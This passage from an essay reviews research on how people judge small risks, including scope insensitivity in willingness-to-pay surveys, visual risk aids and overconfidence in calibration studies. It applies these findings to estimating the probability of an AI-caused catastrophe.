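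Economists have disputed how strong the pattern is. Benjamin and Dougan (1997), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, argued that the original data are compatible with unbiased estimates once we allow for people's limited information. In new survey data, Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena (2001), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, found no underestimation of common risks and a slight overestimation of extremely rare ones, which could arise because estimates can't go below zero. But Armantier (2006), in *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, found both errors, whether people judged the risks to their own age group or to the whole population. He suggested that an earlier study's results differed because people answered several surveys in a row and their first answers influenced the later ones.

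### Judging a danger that has never happened

Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) suspected that newspapers distort people's estimates by reporting dramatic deaths too often. Pachur (2024) tested this in *The perception of dramatic risks* by reanalysing their US data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people overestimated these causes relative to undramatic ones only in the 1978 data. Cases among people's own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their judgments much better than media coverage did. Pachur infers that people can discount examples from the media when these seem a poor guide to how often something happens.

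Nobody can remember a case of a catastrophe caused by AI, and people often can't recall a case of an uncommon disease either. In a second experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, participants recalled more cases of one disease than the other among people they knew in only 24 percent of comparisons. In most of the rest, they recalled no case of either. With no cases to recall, people might rely more on stories and films, but the studies of known causes of death can't show whether they do.

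People may still have good reasons to rank an AI catastrophe above or below some other danger. Estimating its probability is harder because there is no observed frequency to learn from. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention Selvidge's proposal to use familiar events as reference points. An American's yearly risk of dying from a stroke was about 0.1 percent in the 1978 figures, so someone who was sure that an AI catastrophe was more likely than that could put its probability above 0.1 percent. But most of the students were wrong about whether strokes or accidents killed more people. They could have checked that answer in official statistics, but nobody can look up whether an AI catastrophe is more likely than a fatal stroke.

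Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the best remedy for compressed estimates might be to correct them with a fitted curve. Fitting the curve requires events whose rates are known, and we have no such set of AI catastrophes. If feelings about AI shrank differences as much as people's separate estimates for appendicitis and digestive cancer did, people would give answers only about five times apart for risks of 10 and 0.1 percent. But the compression could be much milder, as it was for words, or so severe that the answers came out in the wrong order, and we couldn't tell which from the answers alone.

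## Does concern grow in step when a risk grows tenfold?

People who judge causes of death have to estimate the frequencies themselves. Other researchers have told people exactly how large a risk is and asked how much they would pay to reduce it. If people cared ten times as much about a risk ten times as large, they should usually pay about ten times as much to eliminate it. Most surveys find a much smaller increase.

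The best-known case involves numbers of birds rather than probabilities. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected claims for harm to wildlife that most people value without ever seeing it. Such harm has no market price, so economists use contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), which Exxon funded, tested whether the answers change with the size of the harm. The researchers told one sample that a measure to protect migratory waterfowl would save 2,000 birds, another that it would save 20,000, and a third that it would save 200,000. All three gave "essentially the same answer". William Desvousges recalls that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. Answers were also much the same for a programme against small oil spills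 and one against all oil spills.

Scope insensitivity means that a response changes much less than the quantity it should track. In the bird study, that quantity was a number of animals, but it can also be a probability.

### Why payments should be nearly proportional

Suppose a woman would pay at most $50 for a device that cuts her chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. A cut of 1 in 10,000 equals ten of those smaller cuts, so she should be willing to pay about $500 for it. She might pay a little less for the tenth cut than for the first, because she would have $450 less by then, but that makes little difference out of a year's income.

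Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, derive the rate for a risk of illness from expected utility theory. The same formula works for a risk of death:

payment per unit of risk = (utility if she lives − utility if she dies) ÷ expected utility of one more dollar.

Cutting a risk from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 barely changes the numerator or the denominator of the fraction. The rate therefore stays almost constant, and the payment is close to the rate multiplied by the size of the cut.

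If 100,000 people each pay $50 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they pay $5 million in total and can expect one fewer death. Economists call this rate, $5 million per expected death prevented, the value of a statistical life. In *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues*, workshop proceedings edited by Hsu (1999), Melonie Williams of the US Environmental Protection Agency gives the agency's central estimate as about $5.8 million in 1997 dollars.

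Proportionality fails once the payments become large. As an illustration, suppose that the woman has $50,000 to spend this year, that her utility if she lives rises with the logarithm of what she spends, and that her utility if she dies is zero. With the values set so that she pays $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, the most she would pay to remove a risk p is

payment = $50,000 × (1 − exp(−100p)).

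| Risk removed | Most she would pay | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | |
| 1 in 10,000 | $498 | 10.0 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4,758 | 9.6 times |
| 1 in 100 | $31,606 | 6.6 times |
| 1 in 10 | $49,998 | 1.6 times |

A person might pay almost in proportion to the risk to remove a risk of death of up to about 1 in 1,000. But if she would give up most of her money to escape a 1 percent risk, she has little left to add when the risk is 10 percent. She could pay nearly the same to remove either risk and still feel the full difference between them. Payments for personal safety are therefore a fair test of sensitivity to the size of a risk only when the risks are small.

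### How far the answers fall short

James Hammitt and John Graham surveyed Americans about paying for air bags, and Alan Krupnick and colleagues summarise the results in the proceedings edited by Hsu. Respondents would pay only 23 percent more to reduce a risk by 10 in 10,000 than by 5 in 10,000, when a proportional increase would have been 100 percent. With larger starting risks, they would pay 6 percent more for a reduction of 15 in 10,000 than for one of 10 in 10,000, when a proportional increase would have been 50 percent.

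If payments rose 23 percent with every doubling of the risk reduction, a tenfold larger reduction would only double them. Decision weights can't fully explain so weak a response, because near zero the 1992 curve turns a tenfold difference in probability into roughly a fivefold difference in weight.

Krupnick and colleagues describe similar results from other surveys. In a 1985 British survey by Jones-Lee, Hammerton and Philips, the amounts people would pay to reduce their risk of death on a bus trip by 1 in 100,000 and by 7 in 100,000 did not differ significantly. Smith and Desvousges told people both their chance of exposure to hazardous waste and their chance of dying from it 30 years later if exposed. The amount people would pay to reduce their chance of exposure hardly depended on the size of the reduction.

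Difficulty with fractions is only part of the explanation. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32 percent of people did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Krupnick and colleagues think researchers can largely avoid this mistake by keeping the same denominator throughout. But the two bus risks already had the same denominator, as did the air-bag risks, and nearly everyone can see that 7 is more than 1.

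The use of hypothetical payments isn't enough to explain why answers don't grow in step with the risk, either. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers on the bird study, cites a review of 28 studies that compared stated payments with real ones and found a median exaggeration of 35 percent. If people exaggerate by the same percentage whatever the size of the risk, the ratio between their answers stays the same.

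People who ignore small risks don't explain the flat averages either. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes experiments on insurance and warranties in which many people bid nothing for cover, apparently because the loss seemed too unlikely to bother with. Suppose everyone in a survey would pay $50 per 1 in 100,000 of risk reduction, except that half of them ignore any risk below 1 in 20,000. The average payment would be $25 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 and $500 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, which is twenty times as much for a reduction ten times as large. This cut-off therefore makes the average more sensitive to the size of the reduction. A flat average occurs only if people pay a similar positive amount for both reductions, perhaps because they regard both as "small" and are paying for safety in general.

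### A number with nothing to compare it to

A shopper who reads that a freezer uses 310 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year probably doesn't know whether that is a lot, unless she can compare it with another freezer that uses 150. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues use the term evaluability for how easily a person can judge whether a number is high or low. When she sees a number alone and doesn't know the usual range, it is hard to evaluate and has little effect on how she feels about the thing it describes. This happens even though she understands the number and could say which of two such numbers is larger.

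In experiments for *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and asked them to judge how safe the plant was. The probabilities differed by orders of magnitude, but people's judgments did not differ accordingly when they were given only the numbers. The researchers therefore added comparisons with other risks, such as death in a car accident.

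They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. In particular, people seem to need scenarios that have known probabilities and call up their own feelings of risk. Telling people that a plant is safer than driving doesn't help much if the risk of driving is just another unfamiliar number. A driver who can picture a particular journey, knows how risky it feels and learns its probability can compare the plant's risk with it. With two such journeys of different risk, she could also judge how much two plants differ in risk.

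Evaluability helps to explain why the results depend on a survey's design. An external scope test gives each group one size of reduction and compares the groups, while an internal test gives the same person several sizes. The bird study was external, so each person saw only one number of birds. Boyle points out in the 2010 edition that this is harder for people than shopping, where they can usually compare the alternatives in front of them. Researchers have since moved towards choice experiments, in which people choose among options that differ in several respects. Boyle cites work by Foster and Mourato that found more sensitivity to scope in these experiments than in contingent valuation.

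In an internal test, a person who has just offered €20 to remove one risk can see that she ought to offer more to remove a larger one. She may raise her offer to be consistent, without feeling any more concerned. External tests are harder to pass but give better evidence of how people respond to a single number. Someone judging the probability of one catastrophe is usually in that position, with no other risk to compare it with.

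### Ladders and dots

Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested whether pictures could do the work of comparisons. They asked a national sample of Americans about a side-impact air bag that would lower the yearly risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. For half the sample the risk started at 2.5 in 10,000, and for the other half at 2.0, so one reduction was exactly twice the other. Each person got one of three visual aids or none:

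- A linear scale showed risks as rungs on a ladder, with lower sections drawn proportionately smaller. It marked familiar dangers, such as death by lightning (2 in 10 million a year) and death in a fire (1.5 in 100,000).
- A logarithmic scale had the same kind of markers but gave each factor of ten equal space.
- A large sheet showed 25,000 dots, with notes to convey how many that is. For example, a newborn baby reaches the age of 70 after about 25,000 days.

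Both ladders also came with pictures of communities. A risk of 1 in 10,000, for example, means about one death in a small town.

The preliminary results, from 1,104 interviews, are in the proceedings edited by Hsu. A proportional response would be a ratio of 2.

| Visual aid | Payment for the larger reduction ÷ payment for the smaller |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 |
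| Dots | 1.92 |

In an earlier analysis, Corso and colleagues could rule out complete insensitivity to the size of the risk reduction for people shown the logarithmic scale or the dots, but not for those shown the linear scale or no aid. The final analysis, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001), found that payments were sensitive to the size of the reduction with each of the three aids, but not without one. With the logarithmic scale and the dots, the results were also consistent with full proportionality.

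Pictures seem to help more than verbal comparisons. Hammitt and Graham had earlier converted small risks to minutes in a year to make them clearer, so that a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes. People who saw these analogies were no more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction than those who did not. The conversion replaces one unfamiliar number with another, without giving people a second risk to compare with the first.

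The ranking of the aids is less certain than it looks in the table. Each ratio in the preliminary data has a wide margin of error, roughly 1.3 to 2.9 for the dots and 0.7 to 1.6 for no aid. The difference between those two groups is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and the differences among the three aids are far from significant.

We also can't tell from the data whether people were responding to the absolute reduction in risk, the percentage reduction, or the distance on the page. The reduction from 2.5 to 1.5 was twice as large in absolute terms as the one from 2.0 to 1.5. But the first removes 40 percent of the risk and the second removes 25 percent, so somebody who paid in proportion to the percentage would pay 1.6 times as much for the first. Somebody who went by the distance on a logarithmic ladder would pay about 1.8 times as much.

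On a logarithmic ladder, the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is as long as the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, although the first prevents ten times as many deaths. A person who based her payment on distance along the ladder would pay the same for both. The ladder might still be a good way to show her which risks are larger, and by what factor.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of contingent valuation argue that its famous failures are not typical. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Richard Carson traces the charge of insensitivity to comments Kahneman made in 1986 about a graph of what people would pay to clean up lakes in a Canadian province. Critics had asserted that few tests with independent samples existed apart from those by Kahneman and Exxon's researchers, but Carson counted more than 30. According to the OECD, the method is still controversial after thousands of studies,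 and the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012.

The two sides often mean different things by sensitivity. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY* (Sund and Svensson, 2017) distinguishes weak scope sensitivity, where people pay more for a larger benefit, from strong scope sensitivity, where they pay roughly in proportion to it, at least for small changes. In an example from *Willingness to pay for health gains from an international integrated early warning* (Perry-Duxbury, Himmler and colleagues, 2022), somebody who would pay €50 for one extra year in good health and only €51 for two passes the weak test.

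For *Valuing a Reduction in the Risk of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), Dockins, Dussaux and colleagues ran a large survey in ten countries, asking people whether they would pay a given price to lower their risk of serious kidney disease over five years. The reduction was either 2 or 5 in 1,000, and each person saw only one. At each of the three prices that both groups saw, more people agreed to pay for the larger reduction. The survey presented the risks in numbers and pictures, with a short tutorial, and the researchers excluded people who then failed to pick the most likely of several outcomes. The results show that the size of the reduction mattered, but not that people would pay two and a half times as much for the larger one.

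Sund and Svensson tested a tenfold difference. They asked members of a Swedish web panel to imagine being in poor health and to value a single treatment, which would raise their chance of improving by either 4 or 40 percentage points.

| Health improvement | Average payment for 4 points | Average payment for 40 points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12,002 kronor | 27,032 kronor | 2.3 |
| Large | 14,076 kronor | 26,855 kronor | 1.9 |

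Payments rose with probability, but far less than proportionally. The increase was close to the doubling that Hammitt and Graham's air-bag results would imply for a tenfold difference in probability. People responded even less to the size of the health improvement. The large improvement was about six times the small one on a standard British scale of health, but the payments for the two did not differ significantly.

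Budgets may explain part of this. Ten times 12,002 kronor is about 120,000, nearly a third of the sample's average disposable income for a year. The highest price in the survey was only 36,000 kronor a year, and more than 40 percent of those offered the 40-point gain at that price said yes, so the survey gives little evidence of how much more they might have paid. The evidence that people pay less than ten times as much is stronger than the evidence that they pay only twice as much.

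A limited budget is a weaker justification for not paying in proportion to the reduction in risk when the amounts are small. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, the larger risk reduction was at most twice the smaller, and few people who can afford one air bag would be ruined by paying twice as much for a better one.

Perry-Duxbury and colleagues asked roughly 3,000 people in six European countries what extra tax they would pay each month for a system that gives early warning of epidemics. In the basic version, the system lowered the risk of infection from 4 to 2 percent. Other versions lowered it from 4 to 0 percent, or from 60 to 20 percent. Everyone answered the basic version first and then two others, so they could compare at least some of the risks. People offered more for larger reductions, but again not in proportion. The reduction from 60 to 20 percent is twenty times the basic one, but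 the 1992 curve for losses shrinks that difference to about 7.5-fold, so decision weights would explain some of the shortfall.

### When people don't believe the number

A careful driver may not believe a survey that puts her yearly risk of dying in a crash at 2.5 in 10,000. She may think that the figure describes worse drivers, or that no air bag reduces the risk as much as the survey states. If she then answers based on the risk she thinks she faces, she will seem insensitive to the stated one.

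Suppose someone treats the stated risk as one piece of evidence and moves only halfway to it from her own estimate, on a logarithmic scale. When the stated risk rises tenfold, the risk she believes in rises by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2. Her payments could therefore be exactly proportional to her beliefs and still rise much less than tenfold.

Gerking and colleagues asked parents how likely they thought they and their children were to get heart disease. They then offered a hypothetical vaccine that would remove a randomly chosen percentage of that risk. Parents who thought the risk was lower said they would pay more for each unit of risk removed. Those who put the risk 40 percent below the average would pay at least 70 percent more per unit.

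That is roughly what would happen if parents paid for the percentage reduction and ignored the starting risk. A vaccine that halves a 30 percent risk removes 15 percentage points, and one that halves an 18 percent risk removes 9. If parents pay the same for both, they pay 67 percent more per point for the second. Gerking and colleagues suggest instead that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are healthy than when they are sick. Disbelief in an assigned risk can't explain the result, because the parents estimated the risks themselves.

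People can also answer a different question from the one in the survey. Of the respondents Dockins and colleagues kept, 5.8 percent thought the five-year reduction in risk was permanent, and 9.2 percent considered health benefits the survey had not offered. Eleven percent strongly agreed that they would pay almost any amount to reduce risks to their health. The size of the reduction does not affect the answer of someone who means that literally.

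### Concern is not the same as felt confidence

Before settling on a payment, a person reads a probability, decides whether to believe it, reacts to it, turns the reaction into a sum of money and checks what she can afford. If her payment stays the same when the probability changes, the difference was lost in at least one of these steps, but the payment alone doesn't show which. She may still be able to tell the two probabilities apart. In the kidney survey, 91.5 percent of respondents could pick the outcome with the highest probability.

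The feeling behind a payment also mixes how likely an event is with how bad it would be. Someone who imagines the death of everyone she knows may be about as frightened at 0.1 percent as at 10 percent, because she pictures the same event both times. If she estimates the probability from how worried she is, she will get much the same figure for both. She might do better to ask how surprised she would be if it happened, which is closer to felt confidence. The payment studies did not measure surprise, so they don't show whether it distinguishes probabilities more finely than worry does.

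The chemical-plant experiments come closer to the problem because the researchers asked about safety rather than money, but participants still started with a number and reported a feeling. Researchers could also test whether people can get from a feeling to a number, which matters for an unprecedented catastrophe. They would describe events of known probability without giving the figures and ask separate groups how likely each event feels. Other people would then estimate the probabilities, first from those ratings alone and then with a few familiar risks marked on the same scale. If the marked risks improved their estimates for new events with probabilities near 1 and 0.1 percent, the original ratings must have reflected some of the difference between those probabilities.

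## When people feel almost certain, how often are they wrong?

Participants in the payment surveys reacted to a probability they were given. In calibration experiments, participants instead answer a question, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and say how likely they are to be right. Researchers then check the answers to see whether the error rate is really as low as 0.1 percent when people feel almost certain.

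Researchers need many answers from a person to tell whether she is well calibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) explains the usual method, which is to group the answers by stated confidence and work out what share of each group was correct. A person who gives some of her answers an 80 percent chance of being right is overconfident if 70 percent of them are right, and underconfident if 95 percent are. In the most common format, she first chooses between two answers, so her confidence runs from 50 percent (a pure guess) to 100 percent.

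The Brier score sums up such results in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

score = c(1−c) + average of (stated probability − share in group)² − average of (share in group − c)².

For forecasts of events, c is the share of events that happened, across all forecasts, and "share in group" is the share that happened among events given the same probability. The second part measures calibration. The third measures what forecasters call "resolution", which is how much the share that happened differs between groups.

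Distinguishing between very small risks barely improves a forecaster's Brier score. If half of a set of events have a 10 percent probability and half have a 1 percent probability, a forecaster who gives each event its correct probability beats one who always says 5.5 percent by about 0.002. If the probabilities are 1 and 0.1 percent, the advantage over always saying 0.55 percent is about 0.00002, a hundred times smaller. A good overall score is therefore almost no evidence that someone can tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk.

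### Hard questions and easy ones

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published experiments that included two nearly impossible tasks. In one, people looked at 12 children's drawings and judged whether each came from Europe or Asia. As Plous recounts in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, participants were right 53 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 68 percent. In the other, people studied market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47 percent of the time but were 65 percent confident.

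People who studied ten handwriting samples labelled "European" or "American" then identified 71 percent of new samples correctly, compared with 51 percent for people who studied the same samples without labels. The first group was also much better calibrated.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence gives way to underconfidence when people are right about 75 to 80 percent of the time. Among graduate students answering general-knowledge questions, those who knew most were clearly underconfident about the easiest items, while those who knew least were clearly overconfident about the hardest. To check that the effect didn't come from mixing hard and easy questions in one test, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave a hard test to 48 people and an easy one to 45 others, and got much the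 same result. Clarke had earlier found the effect outside trivia, in an experiment where listeners trying to make out words through noise were overconfident about indistinct words and underconfident about clearer ones.

People notice how hard a task is, but their confidence varies too little from task to task. Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips report a correlation of 0.91 between average confidence and the share of correct answers. But the share correct ranged from 43 to 92 percent, while average confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. People's confidence put the tasks in nearly the right order but varied less than half as much as their accuracy. Their estimates of how many people die from each cause show a similar pattern.

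### A million to one

In 1977, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein, from the same research group, studied high confidence by asking people hundreds of general-knowledge questions. Plous reports that when people said they were 100 percent sure, they were right only 70 to 85 percent of the time.

A percentage scale gives people little room to express extreme confidence, so a second experiment used odds instead. For each pair of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, people chose the one they thought was more common and gave the odds that they were right.

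| Stated odds of being right | Stated chance of error | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25% | about 25% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% down to 0.0001% | 10 to 15% |

To test whether people had simply misunderstood odds, the researchers gave another group a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities, with a chart for converting one into the other. This group still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more when about 4 to 1 would have been right, and 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been right. Their answers at 1,000 to 1 were therefore wrong about 17 percent of the time, rather than the 0.1 percent those odds imply.

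Most people seem to have meant the odds they gave, since they were willing to bet money on them. When the researchers asked 42 people whether they would bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, 39 agreed, though they would have lost more than $140 in total. In another group, 13 of 19 people agreed to bets that the researchers actually played. These 13 were wrong on 12 percent of the answers, at least six times as often as their odds implied, and each would have lost between $1 and $11 if the researchers had not waived the debts.

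The odds were badly calibrated, but they could still have resolution if people were right more often when they gave higher odds. Accuracy did not rise appreciably between odds of 3 to 1 and 100 to 1, which correspond to stated chances of error of 25 percent and 1 percent. Answers given a 1 percent chance of error were therefore not appreciably more accurate than answers given a 10 percent chance. At higher odds, the share of wrong answers fell from 27 percent at 100 to 1 to between 10 and 15 percent at 10,000 to 1 and above. Measured in log odds, stated confidence rose by between 4.6 and 9.2 units over this range and accuracy by between 0.7 and 1.2, so accuracy rose between a twelfth and a quarter as fast as stated confidence.

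Even this improvement may not come from individuals sensing finer degrees of confidence. The figures pool everyone's answers, so if the people who gave enormous odds also knew more about causes of death, accuracy would rise with the odds even if no one could tell which of their own answers were more likely to be right. People may also have kept the largest odds for pairs that were obvious to anyone.

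Researchers find similar results when they ask people for ranges. They might ask for a low and a high figure for a country's population, set so that the person is 98 percent sure the true value lies between them. Plous reports that in nearly 15,000 such judgments, the true value fell outside the range 32 percent of the time, which is sixteen times the 2 percent that people's confidence implied.

### Better numbers without a better feeling

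Training can bring people's stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. People improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

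One round is probably too little for people to develop a finer sense of what they know, but it is enough for them to learn that their numbers are too high. In 1962, Stuart Oskamp saw something similar in undergraduates who judged from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric cases. Those he trained in calibration lowered their average confidence from 78 to 74 percent, while their accuracy stayed at 68 percent. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) suspect that the few methods that reduced overconfidence worked by suggesting how people should change their answers, without improving their sense of how much they knew.

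The difference between calibration and resolution matters for small risks. Someone who learns to say 10 percent whenever they used to say 1 or 0.1 percent may become better calibrated but lose resolution, because their answers no longer distinguish between those two risks.

### How a few mistakes spoil a small probability

Someone can be wrong far too often about her smallest probabilities and still be very good at telling risks apart. Suppose she has to label 20,000 possible events, 10,000 with a true probability of 0.1 percent and 10,000 with a true probability of 10 percent. She knows what both labels mean, and she mislabels only 2 percent of each kind.

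Suppose a forecaster gives each of 10,000 events a 0.1 percent chance of happening. That estimate is correct for 9,800 of them, and about 10 of those will happen. The other 200 actually have a 10 percent chance, so about 20 of those will happen. In total, about 30 events will happen, two thirds of them from the 2 percent she misjudged. That is a rate of 0.3 percent, three times what she estimated.

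The "10 percent" label remains nearly accurate. About 980 of the 9,800 correctly labeled events will happen, and the 200 mislabeled ones add almost nothing, so the overall rate is 9.8 percent. Mistakes were equally common in both directions, but they made only the smaller figure much less accurate.

How far off the "0.1 percent" label is depends on how many 10 percent events there are. With ten times as many and the same rate of mistakes, events labelled "0.1 percent" happen about 1.8 percent of the time. With a tenth as many, they happen about 0.12 percent of the time, close to the labelled rate.

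Occasional slips can't explain the answers given at odds of 1,000 to 1, however, because 17 percent of those were wrong. Confusing 0.1 percent risks with 10 percent risks couldn't push the error rate above 10 percent. If the answers were a mixture of pure guesses and answers that were wrong only as often as the odds implied, about a third would have to be guesses. Misconceptions could produce the same error rate with only about a fifth of the answers, if the questions involved were all as misleading as the choice between accidents and strokes (80 percent wrong).

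### Is the hard-easy effect real?

Random error alone can make an unbiased person look overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) examines why experiments that sort judgments by the true probability usually find underconfidence, while those that sort by the stated probability usually find overconfidence. Random error can produce both results from the same judgments.

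Random errors in reporting confidence can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident. Suppose a woman's private judgments are perfectly calibrated and fall equally often at 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. When she reports one, the number she gives is 10 points too high a quarter of the time and 10 points too low a quarter of the time. She says "100 percent" only when she overstates a 90, so she is right on 90 percent of those answers and looks overconfident. She says "50 percent" only when she understates a 60, so she is right on 60 percent of those answers and looks underconfident.

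Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that several such artefacts make up most of the hard-easy effect:

- On a scale from 50 to 100 percent, errors have only one way to go at the ends. Somebody who gets everything right can only be underconfident, and somebody who is guessing can only be overconfident.
- Researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence, so luck counts twice. Suppose a man is 75 percent confident and would get 75 percent right in the long run. If bad luck leaves him with 70 percent on one set of questions, the set looks hard and he looks 5 points overconfident. A lucky 80 percent makes another set look easy and him look underconfident.
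- Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, which produces regression toward the mean, as it did with causes of death.

Another explanation for overconfidence is the choice of questions. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so someone asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia may go wrong by following a clue that usually works. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed a theory of when overconfidence and the hard-easy effect should appear, disappear or reverse. According to theories of this kind, people's confidence matches how well their clues work in ordinary surroundings, so people should be well calibrated on questions drawn at random, such as which of two randomly chosen German cities is larger.

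Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from randomly drawn ones.

| | Selected questions | Randomly drawn questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

Critics had objected that the randomly drawn questions were easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared hard sets with 65 percent of answers correct in both, and found overconfidence of 10 points for selected questions and 5 for randomly drawn ones. The choice of questions matters, but some overconfidence remained on the hard sets even when the questions were randomly drawn.

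They then measured how steeply overconfidence fell as questions got easier, using 17 of their own sets of randomly drawn questions. Before any correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for each extra 10 points of accuracy. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and for the double counting of luck, the drop was only 2.0 points. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the margin of error allows a drop of nearly 5 points. They showed that the standard evidence for the effect is weak, but the effect could still exist.

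In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) mathematically derives the conditions under which the hard-easy effect must appear and finds that nearly every kind of judge will show it. Researchers therefore can't determine which explanation of the effect is right just by observing it.

If noise is what makes near-certain answers fail, people are unbiased but still can't reliably distinguish small risks by how confident they feel. To reproduce their calibration curve without any bias, Juslin and colleagues needed random errors with a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If errors were that large across the whole scale, a person would have a 67 percent chance of correctly ranking 90 percent below 99 percent, and a 52 percent chance of correctly ranking 99 percent below 99.9 percent. The errors are probably smaller near certainty,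 and part of the 14 points may come from differences in how people use the scale.

In *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separate three things that researchers had called overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself compared with others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. On difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they make the opposite mistakes.

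Imperfect information can explain this even if people aren't vain. Suppose a student expects to get 7 out of 10 on a quiz, finds it hard and gets 3. She has only a rough sense of how badly it went, so she guesses 5. She knows even less about how the others did, so she stays closer to her original expectation and guesses that they averaged 6. She has overestimated her score and also placed herself below average. Noisy readings of a probability pull estimates towards an expectation in the same way.

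The third kind, which Moore and Healy call overprecision, seems to be more persistent than the other two and is the closest to being 99.9 percent sure that no disaster will happen. The dispute over the hard-easy effect is mostly about averages over a whole quiz. Near-certain answers are sometimes wrong whichever side is right, though the dispute leaves the reason open. Juslin and colleagues themselves note that people who claim complete certainty are routinely right less than 100 percent of the time. The exact error rates are less certain. Pairs that mislead most people may have inflated the rate for causes of death, and a random sample of questions might well have given a lower one.

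### Feeling sure about something that has never happened

Plous mentions weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as people who are well calibrated, and all of them soon learn whether they were right. Doctors diagnosing pneumonia, however, were overconfident. Nobody has had feedback on a judgment about a catastrophe caused by AI, so a person's confidence about it is likely to resemble their confidence on a hard question.

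Expertise may not solve this. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76 percent right on both and were no better calibrated in their own subject. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, which covers climate science, psychological statistics and investment, found that experts were less overconfident than other people, but their resolution (how much accuracy varied with confidence) was about as low.

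Reading more about a case can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a 1965 experiment by Oskamp, psychologists and students read a case study of a troubled young man in four parts and answered the same five-choice questions after each part. After the first part, they were 33 percent confident and right 26 percent of the time. Their confidence grew with every part, but their accuracy didn't increase significantly. By the end, more than 90 percent were overconfident.

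Confidence can be almost unrelated to accuracy. Plous and Philip Zimbardo published a magazine quiz that described ten events or policies involving the United States and the Soviet Union, with the names removed. About 3,500 readers tried to identify which country each one was about. They averaged 4.9 correct out of 10, and the typical correlation between a reader's confidence and accuracy was only 0.08. The most confident readers averaged 5.1. The volunteers were not a random sample, and the questions were probably harder than most, but the debate about AI is more like political questions on which people hold strong views than like questions about absinthe.

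Someone who feels almost certain that AI won't cause a catastrophe could therefore feel that way whether the true risk is 0.1 percent, 1 percent or 10 percent. It would be a mistake to correct her estimate by a fixed amount, for instance by replacing her 0.1 percent with the 17 percent error rate found at odds of 1,000 to 1. The people in that experiment were choosing between two causes of death, so even a blind guess would have been right half the time. Nobody knows the equivalent baseline for unprecedented catastrophes.

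The mislabelling example shows that the direction of the error is also unknown. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible events with a probability of 0.1 percent and only 1,000 with a probability of 10 percent, and a person again mistakes 2 percent of each kind for the other. Her "0.1 percent" label is almost exactly right. But she gives the "10 percent" label to 980 events that have that probability and 20,000 that don't, and only about 0.6 percent of them happen, so her "10 percent" estimates are about 18 times too high. Whether to raise a low estimate or lower a high one depends on how common serious dangers are among the things people worry about, and calibration experiments don't measure that.

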